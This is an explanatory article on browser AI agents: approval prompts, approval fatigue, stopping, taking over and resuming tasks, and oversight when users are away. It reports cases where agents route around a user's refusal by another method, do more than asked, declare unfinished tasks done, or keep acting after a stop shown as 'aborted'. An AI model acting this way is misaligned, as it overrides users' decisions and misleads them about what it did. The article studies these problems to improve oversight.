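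It is less clear how reliably Comet asks. The AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry reports no situation in which it asked for approval, although the testing may have happened before these changes. Companies can set stricter rules than Perplexity's defaults. According to Morales's *Managing Comet Assistant permissions*, an administrator can remove the "Always Allow" option or limit the assistant to reading certain sites.

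| Step | Chrome auto browse, 2026 | ChatGPT cloud browser, late 2026 | Comet, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying | User does it | Confirmation | Confirmation |
| Signing in | Permission to use a saved password | User types the password into a form | Confirmation |
| Sending an email | Confirmation | Confirmation if hard to reverse | Confirmation |
| Submitting an ordinary form | Confirmation | Only if it has serious consequences | Covered by the permission for the task |
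| Source | Google | OpenAI | TechRadar, ICAI, Evoke Security |

Anthropic's Chrome extension lets users give permission for a website instead of a single task. If a user selects "Always allow actions on this site", Claude can act there without asking each time. According to Anthropic, Claude still asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation. Unlike Comet's permission, which ends with the task, a site permission still applies a month later, when the user may have forgotten giving it.

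### Weighing a question against an interruption

An agent that asked before every click would save its user no time. In 1999, Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz treated the decision to ask as a trade-off in his work on mixed-initiative interfaces, in which a person and a program share control of a task. One such program, LookOut, found scheduling tasks in a user's emails, according to *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025). A program like this can act on its guess about what the user wants, ask the user or do nothing. The best choice depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do.

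In simple form, a browser agent should ask when:

chance the action is wrong × chance the user catches it × loss > cost of the interruption

Suppose 2% of an agent's hotel bookings are wrong, the user would catch 80% of the wrong ones if asked, and a wrong booking costs $200. Asking saves 0.02 × 0.8 × $200, or $3.20, on average. If the user spends two minutes on the question and values that time at $30 an hour, the interruption costs $1, so the agent should ask. With these figures, asking is worthwhile only when a mistake would cost more than $62.50. If a mistake would cost $20, for example, asking saves only 32 cents.

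Now suppose the user approves most requests without reading them and catches only 20% of the mistakes. If the agent doesn't ask about the $200 booking, mistakes cost $4 on average. Asking reduces that to $3.20, but the 80 cents saved is less than the $1 of attention the question takes. So asking is no longer worthwhile, even though the booking is still risky.

A better response is to change the other numbers. Choosing a refundable room might reduce the loss to $20. Leaving the payment to the user, as Chrome does, at least shows them the booking, though a hurried person can press "Pay" as carelessly as "Approve".

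Unnecessary questions can also make important ones less effective. Suppose an agent asks about ten $20 purchases before it reaches the hotel, and by then the user's chance of catching a mistake has dropped from 80% to 60%. The ten questions save $3.20 but use $10 worth of the user's attention, and they reduce the value of the hotel question by 80 cents.

### Choices that aren't mistakes

The formula leaves out acceptable choices that the user would have made differently. Peng and colleagues observed such choices in a one-week field study of four blind or low-vision people using a browser agent. One participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water. Several flavours had the same price but different ratings, and the agent picked one without mentioning the others. Of the tasks the agent could attempt, 19% lacked necessary details and 13% had several equally good options.

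The researchers then built Morae, an agent that pauses at such points. At each step, it generates questions about what the user might want and tries to answer them from the request, the page and its earlier actions. If an important question remains open, it stops and shows the user the options.

In a test on 256 tasks, Morae made 69.8% of the pauses it should have made, compared with 59.1% for OpenAI's Operator. Of the pauses Morae made, 59.7% were correct, about the same as Operator's 58.7%, so roughly four in ten of Morae's pauses were unnecessary or came too early.

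| Tasks completed correctly | Morae | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that required a pause | 65.6% | 50.8% |
| Tasks that didn't | 44.8% | 55.5% |
| All tasks | 55.2% | 53.1% |

Morae did better than Operator on tasks where the agent needed to ask the user a question, and worse on the others. Weaker navigation may partly explain its lower score on the others, since OpenAI had trained Operator specifically to use websites. Both agents are more than a year old, and newer ones would probably complete more tasks.

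Ten other blind or low-vision people then tried Morae, Operator and a simpler agent on everyday tasks, such as adding a calendar event. They took 129 seconds per task with Morae and 87 with Operator, mainly because Morae gave them choices to make. They completed more tasks with Morae, 5.5 compared with 3.9, and made more choices that matched their preferences. All ten preferred Morae.

At $30 an hour, the extra 43 seconds cost about 36 cents, well below the $1 in the hotel example. But the participants were following the agent as it worked. Someone writing a report while the agent runs in the background also has to stop, recall what the agent was doing, and then find their place again. The 43 seconds don't include that time, which is probably longer.

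### How often agents ask when they should

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, asked for approval in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, such as before sending an email or buying something. The rates for critical actions were higher, at 100% for financial transactions and for changes to who can access a document, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. OpenAI said the 91.0% was an underestimate because of limitations in the test.

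According to a summary by Tabbit, a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.93 on confirmations in general, 0.99 on high-risk messages and 0.98 on payments and other financial transactions. If 0.98 held in everyday use, the model would fail to ask before one purchase in fifty. The tests may have changed between the two models, so the lower figure for purchases doesn't necessarily mean agents got worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions.

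These rates measure only missed questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%, even though its user would soon stop reading the questions. OpenAI's figures would be more useful alongside a measure of unnecessary questions, like the precision figure for Morae.

### Approval fatigue

People who see the same kind of request many times stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. The best measurements of it come from programmers, whose coding agents may ask for permission dozens of times a day.

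According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they look more closely at a plan than at a single command, though they may also reject a plan just because they wanted something different.

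An experiment for Anthropic tested attention more directly. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people perform badly. The testers also worked in a test environment, with nothing of their own to lose. Someone spending their own money would probably be more careful, but the low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline over a session, since they stayed the same throughout.

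*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) showed people requests for actions that went beyond the task. Participants who relied on approving actions as they came up approved 40.3% of these requests (96 of 238). Those who had written rules in advance approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that still reached them. Written rules also gave worse protection overall, blocking 25 percentage points less overreach than asking each time among the first 94 participants.

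The lower the user's catch rate, the larger the possible loss must be to justify a question. With the same 2% chance of a mistake and $1 interruption, the agent should ask a user who catches 60% of mistakes about any loss above about $83. The threshold rises to about $294 at a 17% catch rate and $1,000 at 5%. An agent that has already asked 50 questions would therefore need a much larger possible loss to justify the next one.

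A heavy user of browser agents could reach 50 quickly. A Google AI Ultra subscriber who used all 200 daily auto browse tasks would have to approve 200 plans a day, not counting confirmations for forms or calendar entries.

Tired users also turn prompts off. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 people who used AI agents. Only three read permission prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do. A browser could make the same mistake by asking "Submit this form?" instead of "Book Saturday at 7 for four people, with a $40 cancellation fee?"

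One remedy is to ask only before actions that are hard to undo or could do serious damage. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that ask once about a whole plan. This fits evidence that people examine plans more closely, but a plan to "book the cheaper hotel" leaves out the final price and the cancellation terms.

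Another way is to make the easy answer safer. *Options, Not Clicks* describes a tool that attaches a limit to each "Always Allow", such as sending email only to addresses at one company. Users granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as the ordinary "Always Allow", and each one covered much less. Comet's task-long permission could work the same way if it covered only the sites in the user's request.

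Letting the agent learn from past answers would be riskier. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline, so a system could be wrong to treat them as a sign of growing trust. Participants also described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked.

Refusing a request may not stop an agent, because agents generally look for another way to finish the task. If a user won't let an agent message a landlord through a rental site, the agent might try email instead. It helps if the user says whether they object to the method or to the action itself.

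### When nobody answers

Approval fatigue affects users who are present, but a user who has left may not see the question at all. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that a user can't start a large task and walk away if the agent keeps asking for approval.

The agent can wait, give up after a time limit or look for another way. Waiting is the most common choice:

- **Chrome:** Auto browse shows a notification at the top of the browser. Someone working in another program may miss it, and Google doesn't give a time limit.
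- **Gemini Spark:** As in the earlier example of the closed laptop, a task in the remote browser stops at a sign-in page until the user takes over.
- **ChatGPT:** The cloud browser pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. OpenAI doesn't give a time limit either.
- **Comet:** If the user refuses to let Comet control the browser, it tries to do the job without it and keeps to that choice for the rest of the task, according to AiNews' *Perplexity Upgrades Comet Assistant With Smarter Web Actions & Multi-Tab Control*, an article written with help from ChatGPT. Reports of the update don't explain what happens if the user never answers.

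In July 2025, ChatGPT agent had a stricter rule for sensitive contexts, such as a logged-in email or bank account. It switched to Watch Mode and paused whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. The user had to stay present, which ruled out background work on those sites. OpenAI's description of the newer cloud browser does not mention such a rule.

Waiting also has a cost, since the room may be gone by the time the user answers. If there is a 10% chance that the price rises by $50 while the agent waits, the delay costs $5 on average. With that included, asking costs $6 and saves only $3.20. Under the formula, the agent should then book without asking, even though nobody is around to notice a mistake.

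The agent should preferably stop at a point where waiting does no harm, if it can. For example, it could reserve a room with free cancellation and ask the user to confirm it later, or leave the items in a cart. The user can also decide in advance what the agent should do if they don't answer, such as "If I haven't answered by six, don't book anything." That avoids a late approval for a trip the user has since arranged another way.

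Many questions arise only on later pages, so an agent can't ask them all before the user leaves. Peng and colleagues tested a version of their agent that listed possible ambiguities only at the start. It made 40.8% of the necessary pauses, compared with 69.8% for the version that kept checking. In their tests, tasks took 5.4 steps on average, and the pause typically came at step 3.8. A question at the same point in the five-minute Chicago comparison would come after about three and a half minutes, and a user who left after approving the plan would miss it.

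### When the page changes before the answer

The details of an action may change before the user approves it. Suppose an agent finds a room for $180 at 5:40 and asks whether to book it. The user says yes at 9:00, but the price is now $230. If the agent books the room without checking the price again, the user pays $50 more than they agreed to.

Computer scientists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, because a program checks something and then acts as if it were still true. Browser agents have it even without a person in the loop, since the page can change while the model is choosing its next action. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. They looked at three kinds of change:

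- **Layout:** On the Forbes homepage, an advertisement can load over the spot where the agent is about to click.
- **Data:** In one test, the agent was to buy a ticket only if it cost $600 or less, and the price went from $500 to $700 while the agent was deciding.
- **Expiry:** A one-time password can stop working before the agent submits it, and an agent that keeps retrying too slowly may never get in.

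All ten agents failed on at least one of these, and most were vulnerable to all three. Agents that click on screen coordinates were the easiest to misdirect. Agents that select a page element, such as a button, often coped with layout changes because the click either landed on the button in its new position or failed. This didn't help when the button didn't move but the price beside it changed. The tests didn't include Chrome or Comet, so they don't show how often those products fail.

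The agents in these tests were exposed to changes on the page for the seconds the model took to choose an action. Waiting for a person extends that time to minutes or hours, so a price or a room's availability is much more likely to change. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) also note in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a permission prompt may appear after the agent has formed its plan, when its information about the screen is already out of date.

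Jiang and colleagues address this by checking the page again immediately before the agent acts. Their tool records changes to the page's structure, text and layout while the model is deciding. If it finds any, it cancels the action and alerts the user. This shortens the risky period from seconds to roughly a few hundred milliseconds and adds almost no delay.

Each alert, though, gives a user who is away another question to answer. Hotel pages change constantly as advertisements rotate and counters update, so a browser that cancelled after any change might never finish the booking. It would be better for the agent to compare only what the user approved: the hotel, the dates, the total price and the cancellation terms. If those still match at nine o'clock, the agent can book the room.

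If the price has changed, the agent should ask again, but a user who replies every three hours may keep approving prices that are no longer available. The agent could instead get approval for a price limit and a deadline from the start, for example by asking "Book this room tonight for up to $195?" It then needs to ask again only if the price exceeds the limit or the deadline passes.

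## How the user stops, takes over and resumes a task

A user who comes back at nine and finds that the room now costs $230 can approve or refuse the new price, stop the agent, finish the booking by hand, or pick a different room and let the agent fill in the rest. Browsers have buttons for all of this, but it isn't always obvious what a button will stop. Once the user has changed something, the agent has to work out the current state of the task.

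### The controls in Chrome and other browsers

Suppose auto browse is booking a hotel in Chrome while the user answers email, and the user remembers that the room has to be refundable. They click "Switch tabs" to open the agent's tab, click "Take over task", and select a refundable room. Then they go back to the Gemini chat and click "Resume" or "Give back task", and the agent continues with the guest details.

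According to Google, the user can take over at any time, even if the agent hasn't asked them to. Clicking "Stop" in the chat or closing the agent's tab ends the task, so someone clearing out old tabs could end a booking halfway through.

Edge's agent launched as Copilot Actions and has since been renamed. Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot* describes it, in August 2026, as rolling out to Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers in the US. When the user stops a task, they control the tab, and Copilot takes no more screenshots until they restart the task. Copilot can't use the browser's saved passwords or payment cards, so the user has to take over to enter them. Screenshots resume with the task, so it would be wise to move past the page with the card number before handing the task back.

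Opera Neon shows the agent's plan and next steps in a side panel. Users can pause the agent or take over, and Opera says they can also stop or redirect it. According to the AI Agent Index, some steps that need the user's input require the user to press a play button before the agent continues. For Comet, the AI Agent Index records only that the user can pause or stop the agent at any time.

| Product | Date | Stop | Take over | Hand back | Source |
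|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome auto browse | Second half of 2026 | "Stop" in the chat, or close the tab | "Take over task" on the agent's tab | "Resume" or "Give back task" in the chat | Google |
| Edge, Browse with Copilot | August 2026 | At any time | At any time | Start the task again | Microsoft |
| Opera Neon | Since September 2025 | Pause or stop at any time | At any time | Play button on some steps | Opera, AI Agent Index |
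| Comet | October 2025 | Pause or stop at any time | From the background assistant's dashboard | Not stated | AI Agent Index, BusinessGhana |
| ChatGPT cloud browser | August 2026 | At any time | When ChatGPT asks, for example to sign in | Agent resumes after the sign-in | OpenAI |

OpenAI advises users to stop the cloud browser if it opens the wrong site or uses incorrect information, and to stop the desktop app's built-in browser if it uses the wrong account or page. Someone has to be looking at the page to follow this advice.

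### Stopping the browsing or cancelling the task

Gemini Spark has two stop buttons. The one in Chrome's side panel ends only the browsing there, and Gemini may continue in the remote browser or, according to Google, use a different tool or give up. To cancel the whole task, the user has to click "Stop" in Spark's own text box.

This matters most when the user stops the agent because it is doing the wrong thing. Suppose Spark is booking a Denver hotel for the wrong weekend. The user notices and clicks "Stop" in the side panel, and the tab goes idle. Spark doesn't learn from the click that the dates are wrong, so it could open the remote browser and start the same booking there while the user believes the job is over. Spark would probably still wait for the user before paying, but the hours until then would be lost. A stop button that let the user choose between stopping Spark in this browser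 and cancelling the whole task would avoid the confusion.

Cancelling one run of a recurring task presumably leaves its schedule in place. A household that stops Thursday's grocery order because it is going away for a month should also pause the schedule.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) argues that agents are hard to stop because control over them is spread among several parties, so a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. It compares them with escalators, which anyone can stop with one button, and with chemical plants and railways. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening, nobody had stopped the system. For agents, the usual obstacle was technical, while for economic and informational harms it was more often a lack of legal authority. Most of these incidents were far more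 serious than a mistaken booking, and some involved systems very different from a browser, but Spark's two buttons are a small example of the same problem.

### When an action is already under way

A button that cancels the whole task may not stop the step in progress. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) points out that designers must choose whether the agent aborts that step immediately or finishes it first.

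The screen may also show that an action has stopped when it is still running. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a test of a harness, the software that connects an AI model to its tools. In all three attempts, the tester interrupted a 30-second command and the harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and made its change. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used toolkits for building agents and found that pausing, cancelling or timing out a run did not reliably prevent further actions in any of them.

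Neither test involved a commercial browser, but a website can produce the same result. Suppose the agent clicks "Book" and the user presses "Stop" one second later. The browser has already sent the request, so the hotel's server may still complete the reservation. The user sees a stopped task and no confirmation page, assumes nothing happened, and books another room by hand.

After a stop or a report of success, the user should first check the site's own list of reservations. OpenAI similarly advises users to check the source or result before trying again if the cloud browser's last screenshot appears blank, because the task may have succeeded.

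### What a stop can't undo

Stopping a task prevents later steps but doesn't reverse earlier ones, though the user can reverse some of them. *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (2026) defines an action as reversible if a limited number of further steps, such as going back a page or clearing a form, returns the site to an equivalent state with no lasting side effects. That state includes what the site's server has stored as well as what is on the screen.

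| The agent's action | What remains after a stop | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Scrolls or opens a menu | Nothing of importance | Nothing needed |
| Sets a price filter or fills in a form | The open page | Reset the filter or clear the form |
| Adds an item to a cart | The item, in every tab that uses the account | Remove it |
| Books a refundable room | A reservation, an email and perhaps a charge | Cancel before the deadline |
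| Sends an email | A message in someone else's inbox | Send a correction |

By this definition, booking even a refundable room is irreversible, because cancelling it leaves a confirmation email and possibly a charge that takes days to disappear. Most people use the word less strictly in everyday speech. In practice, users usually need to know how much money or effort it would take to put things right, and how long they have to do it.

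It can be hard to tell from the screen which kind of action is next. Chen and colleagues note that an ordinary click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation. Some sites have no final button and save each change to a setting immediately.

The later a user notices a mistake, the more there may be to undo. A user who checks every five minutes will find a visible mistake two and a half minutes after it happens, on average. At the ten seconds per turn assumed earlier, the agent will have taken about 15 more turns by then. If one of them submitted a form, stopping the agent will not undo the submission.

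Stopping an agent immediately can cause problems. An agent moving a reservation to another hotel might cancel the old room before it books the new one, and if the user stops it between the two steps, they have nowhere to stay. The EU's AI Act, which Perez quotes, requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop procedure that brings them to a halt "in a safe state". That rule is unlikely to cover a hotel booking, but the idea is a good one for browsers. The agent could book the new room first, so that the user has a room whenever they stop it.

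### What the agent has to do when it gets the page back

When the user clicks "Resume", the agent's information about the page is out of date. Suppose the agent had selected a standard room and was about to enter the guest's name when the user took over. The user then switched to a refundable room, which costs more, and typed the name. The agent has to notice both changes, keep the new room instead of restoring its own choice, accept the new price, and skip the name.

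*CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) describes a research extension for Chrome of the same name, which shows each step the agent proposes for up to five seconds and then carries it out unless the user objects. If the user pauses the agent, the extension records their clicks, typing and scrolling. A language model removes irrelevant actions and rewrites the rest in the format of the agent's own steps. When the agent resumes, it receives one history containing its steps and the user's, so that it doesn't repeat what the user has done.

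A record of clicks misses anything the user does outside the browser, such as phoning the hotel and getting a better rate while the agent is paused. It also doesn't show whether the site accepted the user's changes, so the agent has to look at the page again. *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* describes a tool that, after a failed step, takes a new screenshot, reads the page's address and structure, and plans the remaining steps from there.

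*Lost in Recovery* (2026) gives a checklist for deciding whether an agent can continue from a page as it would have before. The page or view, open pop-ups, filters, sorting, form values and logged-in account must all be the same. After a takeover, the user will have changed some of these on purpose, and the agent should treat those changes as instructions.

A form can look right and still be unfinished. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) reports three runs in which an agent had to rename a Chrome profile to Thomas. The name appeared in the field every time, but in two runs the agent declared the task done while the field was still open for editing, and failed. In the successful run, it first clicked outside the field. A user who types a name and immediately hands the page back could lead the agent to make the same mistake.

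The agent also has to guess what a user's edit means for the rest of the task. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) distinguishes between users who expect an agent to adopt their edits, those who expect it to continue independently, and those who expect it to leave part of the task to them. If someone changes one hotel in a three-city trip to a refundable room, they may want refundable rooms in the other two cities, or they may have doubts only about that hotel. The agent could reasonably ask, since the user has just left the page and is probably still nearby.

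A stop can mislead the agent too. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, when a stop closed an open approval request, the software sent the model a message that the user had denied the request and that the model shouldn't retry. A user who paused the agent only to read the cancellation terms might find on resuming that it won't book the hotel. Khan found the opposite problem in one toolkit, which could repeat steps from before a pause when it resumed. If one of those steps sent an email, the recipient would get two.

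### How well people and agents share a task

Ou and colleagues tested CowPilot on 27 web tasks, with three of the researchers acting as users. They compared an agent alone, the agent with a person who could step in, and a person alone. They ran the agent with both GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

| Who did the tasks | Tasks completed correctly | Agent's steps per task | Person's steps per task |
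|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.48 | 0 |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 6.36 | 1.14 |
| Llama alone | 4% | 7.00 | 0 |
| Llama with a person | 81% | 4.77 | 4.15 |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.93 |

With GPT-4o, the person took 15.2% of the steps and the success rate almost doubled. Much of the improvement may have come from people who took over and finished the task themselves, rather than from small corrections that put the agent back on course. The agent took the final step of a correctly completed task in 52% of cases, hardly more than the 48% it completed alone. With Llama, the figures were 5% and 4%.

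The researchers also knew their own tool, were watching the screen, and stepped in when the agent got stuck or made an obvious mistake. A user in another tab would miss the five-second preview of each step. Today's agents should need less help than GPT-4o did, but their remaining mistakes will be harder for a user to recognise.

In a later study by the same group, *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026), 20 other people each did ten set tasks and ten of their own choosing. On average, they took 1.6 of 8.7 steps themselves in the set tasks and 0.9 of 7.0 in the tasks they chose. They stepped in to correct errors, to add a preference they hadn't mentioned (such as a brand of toothpaste), and to handle things the agent was bad at, including dropdown menus and CAPTCHAs. Some took over before anything had gone wrong, because an earlier attempt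 had failed and they didn't want to risk a mistake they couldn't undo.

The researchers sorted people into four groups by when they stepped in and what they did afterwards. "Collaborative" users stepped in early and briefly, then consistently gave control back. "Hands-on" users stepped in often and alternated with the agent. "Takeover" users waited until late in the task and then usually kept control, often finishing the job themselves. "Hands-off" users rarely intervened. Twenty people are too few to say how common each habit is, but the differences support Chrome's choice to wait for a click on "Resume". An agent that restarted as soon as the user paused typing would get in the way of anyone who meant to finish alone.

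### Changing the instructions halfway

Users can also redirect an agent by sending a new message, without touching its page. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 165 tasks on copies of websites such as an online shop, a map and a forum. They let an agent do about 60% of the steps it would normally take, then sent it an addition ("it needs parking"), a revision ("I meant Saturday") or a retraction ("breakfast doesn't matter").

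Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models, completed 91 of the 165 tasks that gained a requirement midway. It still completed 22 when it was not told about the new requirement. The weakest model completed fewer than a quarter even when told. Most successful runs finished within about ten actions of the change, so an agent that is still struggling after that probably needs the user to step in.

These rates depend on the difficulty of both the task and the change, so they don't show how much the interruption itself hurt performance. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

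In one example, a user asked whether walking or driving to Carnegie Mellon University would be quicker. After the agent had requested a route, the user added that the trip would start at a place called Randyland. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the "From" field and compared times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it changed the field and requested the route again before answering. A reply such as "Got it, starting from Randyland" is therefore weak evidence that the agent has updated the route. The user can check the field or ask for the starting point along with the result.

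Several changes in a row are harder for an agent to handle. In another experiment, each of three messages gave the agent information it needed, so each should have raised its success rate. Opus 4.5 rose from 21% after one message to 42% after three, but DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 21.2% after two to 20.6% after three. Zou and colleagues suggest that a later update can interfere with an earlier one. If a plan has changed several times and the agent hasn't submitted anything yet, it may be better to stop the agent and start again with one complete request.

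### Coming back to a half-finished job

Like the agent, the user has to find out what changed while they were away. Someone who left a hotel search at half past five may not remember at nine whether they asked for breakfast.

*Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that software store each task as five things: its goal, its constraints, its current state, the actions now available, and its history. For the Denver booking, these might be a room for the weekend, the $195 limit, a form complete except for payment, buttons to pay or change the room, and a list of the hotels the agent has ruled out. The user should be able to understand the task without rereading the conversation. If the software can't establish the current state, it should show that the state is unknown instead of showing the last one it recorded.

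The Orvlet prototype gives each job a small label at the edge of the screen with its status and main button. The label fades if the user ignores it for three seconds. The example jobs are playing music, running a countdown and checking share prices, which leave a returning user little to catch up on. The paper presents a design and reports no measurements of how quickly people reorient themselves.

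Guo and colleagues' timings give a rough lower limit on how long a takeover lasts. On the set tasks, people spent about 24 seconds on an average of 1.6 steps, or 15 seconds a step. They were already watching, so this leaves out the time someone needs to get back into a task. If that adds a minute, five separate one-step takeovers would take 6 minutes and 15 seconds, while a single takeover for all five steps would take 2 minutes and 15 seconds. An agent that can safely put off its questions should therefore ask them all at once.

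To resume a task, the user also needs it to have been saved. Opera keeps Neon Do's chats and workflows on its servers for 30 days so that people can return to them. It then deletes the dormant ones from its servers, but the chats remain on the user's device. According to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, a task started in a browser tab can be finished in Claude's desktop, web or mobile app.

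A saved conversation doesn't preserve the web pages, however. Before closing its Atlas browser, OpenAI warned users in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* that open tabs might not transfer and that they couldn't import active logins into another browser. Their ChatGPT conversations were separate and continued, so someone with a half-completed form in Atlas could have kept the discussion of it but lost the form.

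### Journeys in Edge

Microsoft's Journeys helps users return to their own earlier browsing. Someone who compared Lisbon hotels on Sunday and opens Edge on Wednesday may see a card about the trip with a short summary. Up to three cards appear at the bottom of the new tab page.

To make them, Copilot writes a brief summary of each page as the user browses. Microsoft says Copilot combines these summaries with page titles, addresses, searches and Copilot chats. It also considers how long the user stayed on each site and how they got from one to another. Microsoft makes the summaries on its servers and says it doesn't use the data for advertising or to train AI models.

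Journeys leaves out banking and healthcare sites, sign-in details, account numbers, medical topics, adult content and anything the user does in an InPrivate or Guest window. This protects privacy, but some of the jobs people most often put off, such as comparing health insurance, may never produce a card. Microsoft deletes older Journeys and the data behind them after 14 days, so the Journey for a trip that someone researches once a month would be gone by the second visit.

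The feature is off by default, and the user must turn on both the Copilot new tab page and Journeys in Edge's settings. Edge may then offer to build the first cards from recent history, including history from another browser, using only page titles and addresses. Imported history becomes part of Edge's history, where other features may use it. Turning Journeys off stops the collection and deletes the stored data, but the browsing history stays until the user clears it separately.

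Journeys launched in October 2025 as a preview for US users, according to Windows Central's *Copilot in Microsoft Edge can now analyse your browsing history* (2025). By late 2026, Microsoft offered it on Windows and Mac to people signed in with a personal account, and was still extending it to phones. Microsoft's list of supported platforms no longer mentioned a US limit.

Windows Central described the original cards as a one-click way back to related tabs. Microsoft now says that clicking a card opens a chat with Copilot about the topic. Copilot can help compare the hotels again, but a card doesn't hold the dates the user had entered or the room they had selected, so they have to get back to that point in the booking themselves.

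## What happens to human oversight when nobody is watching

The stop button, the takeover button and the confirmation prompt all need somebody at the screen. Google tells users of auto browse that "monitoring your tasks is the most important way to protect against risk" and that Chrome's safeguards don't replace it. Google also holds users responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including mistakes and unexpected purchases.

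Google asks users to be extra watchful when the agent handles an important task, works on sites with financial, legal or medical information, uses connected apps such as Google Workspace, or does anything where a mistake could be a problem. Much of what Google advertises fits this description. Three of its launch examples involve financial records: collecting tax documents, filing expense reports and checking whether bills are paid. Yet Google also offers to let Gemini Spark keep browsing remotely after the user closes the device, when nobody is monitoring it.

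Other companies give similar advice. Anthropic tells users of Claude in Chrome to stop the task immediately if Claude opens unexpected websites, turns to unrelated topics or asks for sensitive information. Users can follow this advice only if they are watching the side panel. OpenAI likewise said that monitoring ChatGPT agent remained important despite its safeguards.

Some of this is ordinary legal caution, but the warning conflicts with the purpose of the product, which is to let users do something else while the agent works. How much a user loses by leaving depends on how much watching would have achieved.

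### The case for setting limits in advance

Watching is a weaker protection than Google's wording suggests. In the experiment for Anthropic described earlier, fewer than one in seven paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command they were shown. If people miss most errors, it may be better to ask them to check fewer things. Foster describes overseeing agents as a problem of allocating human attention, whereas people overseeing older software mainly had to give it commands.

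In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) start from Sheridan's theory of how people supervise automated systems, which divides the supervisor's work into planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. Monitoring is the hardest of these to do well for long, because attention drifts and unusual events start to look normal. Baum and colleagues would therefore put most of the human effort into planning and teaching before the task, and learning after it.

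Some mistakes also show up only across many steps. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that handles a research group leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full calendar or a minor topic. Over a week, though, it disproportionately turns down students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader might have approved every refusal and still objected to the pattern.

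Their alternative is a "normative agenda", a written account of what the agent should respect, which the user prepares before the agent starts. It has four kinds of content. A household might write this one for its weekly grocery order:

| Part of the agenda | What it covers | The household's version |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should achieve, and what takes priority | Milk, bread and coffee by Friday; a substitute is better than nothing |
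| Authorisation boundaries | What the agent may and may not do | One supermarket, $40 a week, no subscriptions |
| Considerations | Values for cases that no rule covers | Don't waste food |
| Escalation triggers | When the agent must stop and ask | A sign-in page, or any item 25% above its usual price |

This agenda would have prevented some of the failures in the earlier grocery example. The ban on subscriptions rules out the coffee subscription, provided the agent recognises what the button does. The price trigger catches the rise from $15 to $26, but only if the agent compares each price with the original one. If coffee rose by a few per cent a week, comparing it with the previous week's price would never set off the trigger. The rule about waste might stop the milk order while the family is on holiday, but only if the agent knew they were away.

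Baum and colleagues don't expect users to anticipate everything at the start. The user reads what the agent did and revises the agenda to cover what it left out before the next round. For example, a household that came home from a holiday to spoiled milk would add a rule about holidays.

For this to work, the agenda must be able to express reasons as well as rules, the person who reads the record must be able to understand it, and changes must take effect before the agent runs again. Baum and colleagues would postpone using a high-risk system that can't meet these conditions. Chrome's browsing history would be a poor record because it lists only the sites the agent visited.

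The agenda also needs to be enforced. If the household only writes it into the prompt, it is only as reliable as the model is at following instructions, so the prepaid card suggested earlier is a better spending limit.

Baum and colleagues make a philosophical case and report no trial. The experiment described earlier is evidence against their case, since user-written rules gave worse protection than asking people about each action. They could answer that they expect a first draft to be incomplete and rely on later revisions, but many browser users will probably write one draft at most.

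### How checking gets lost

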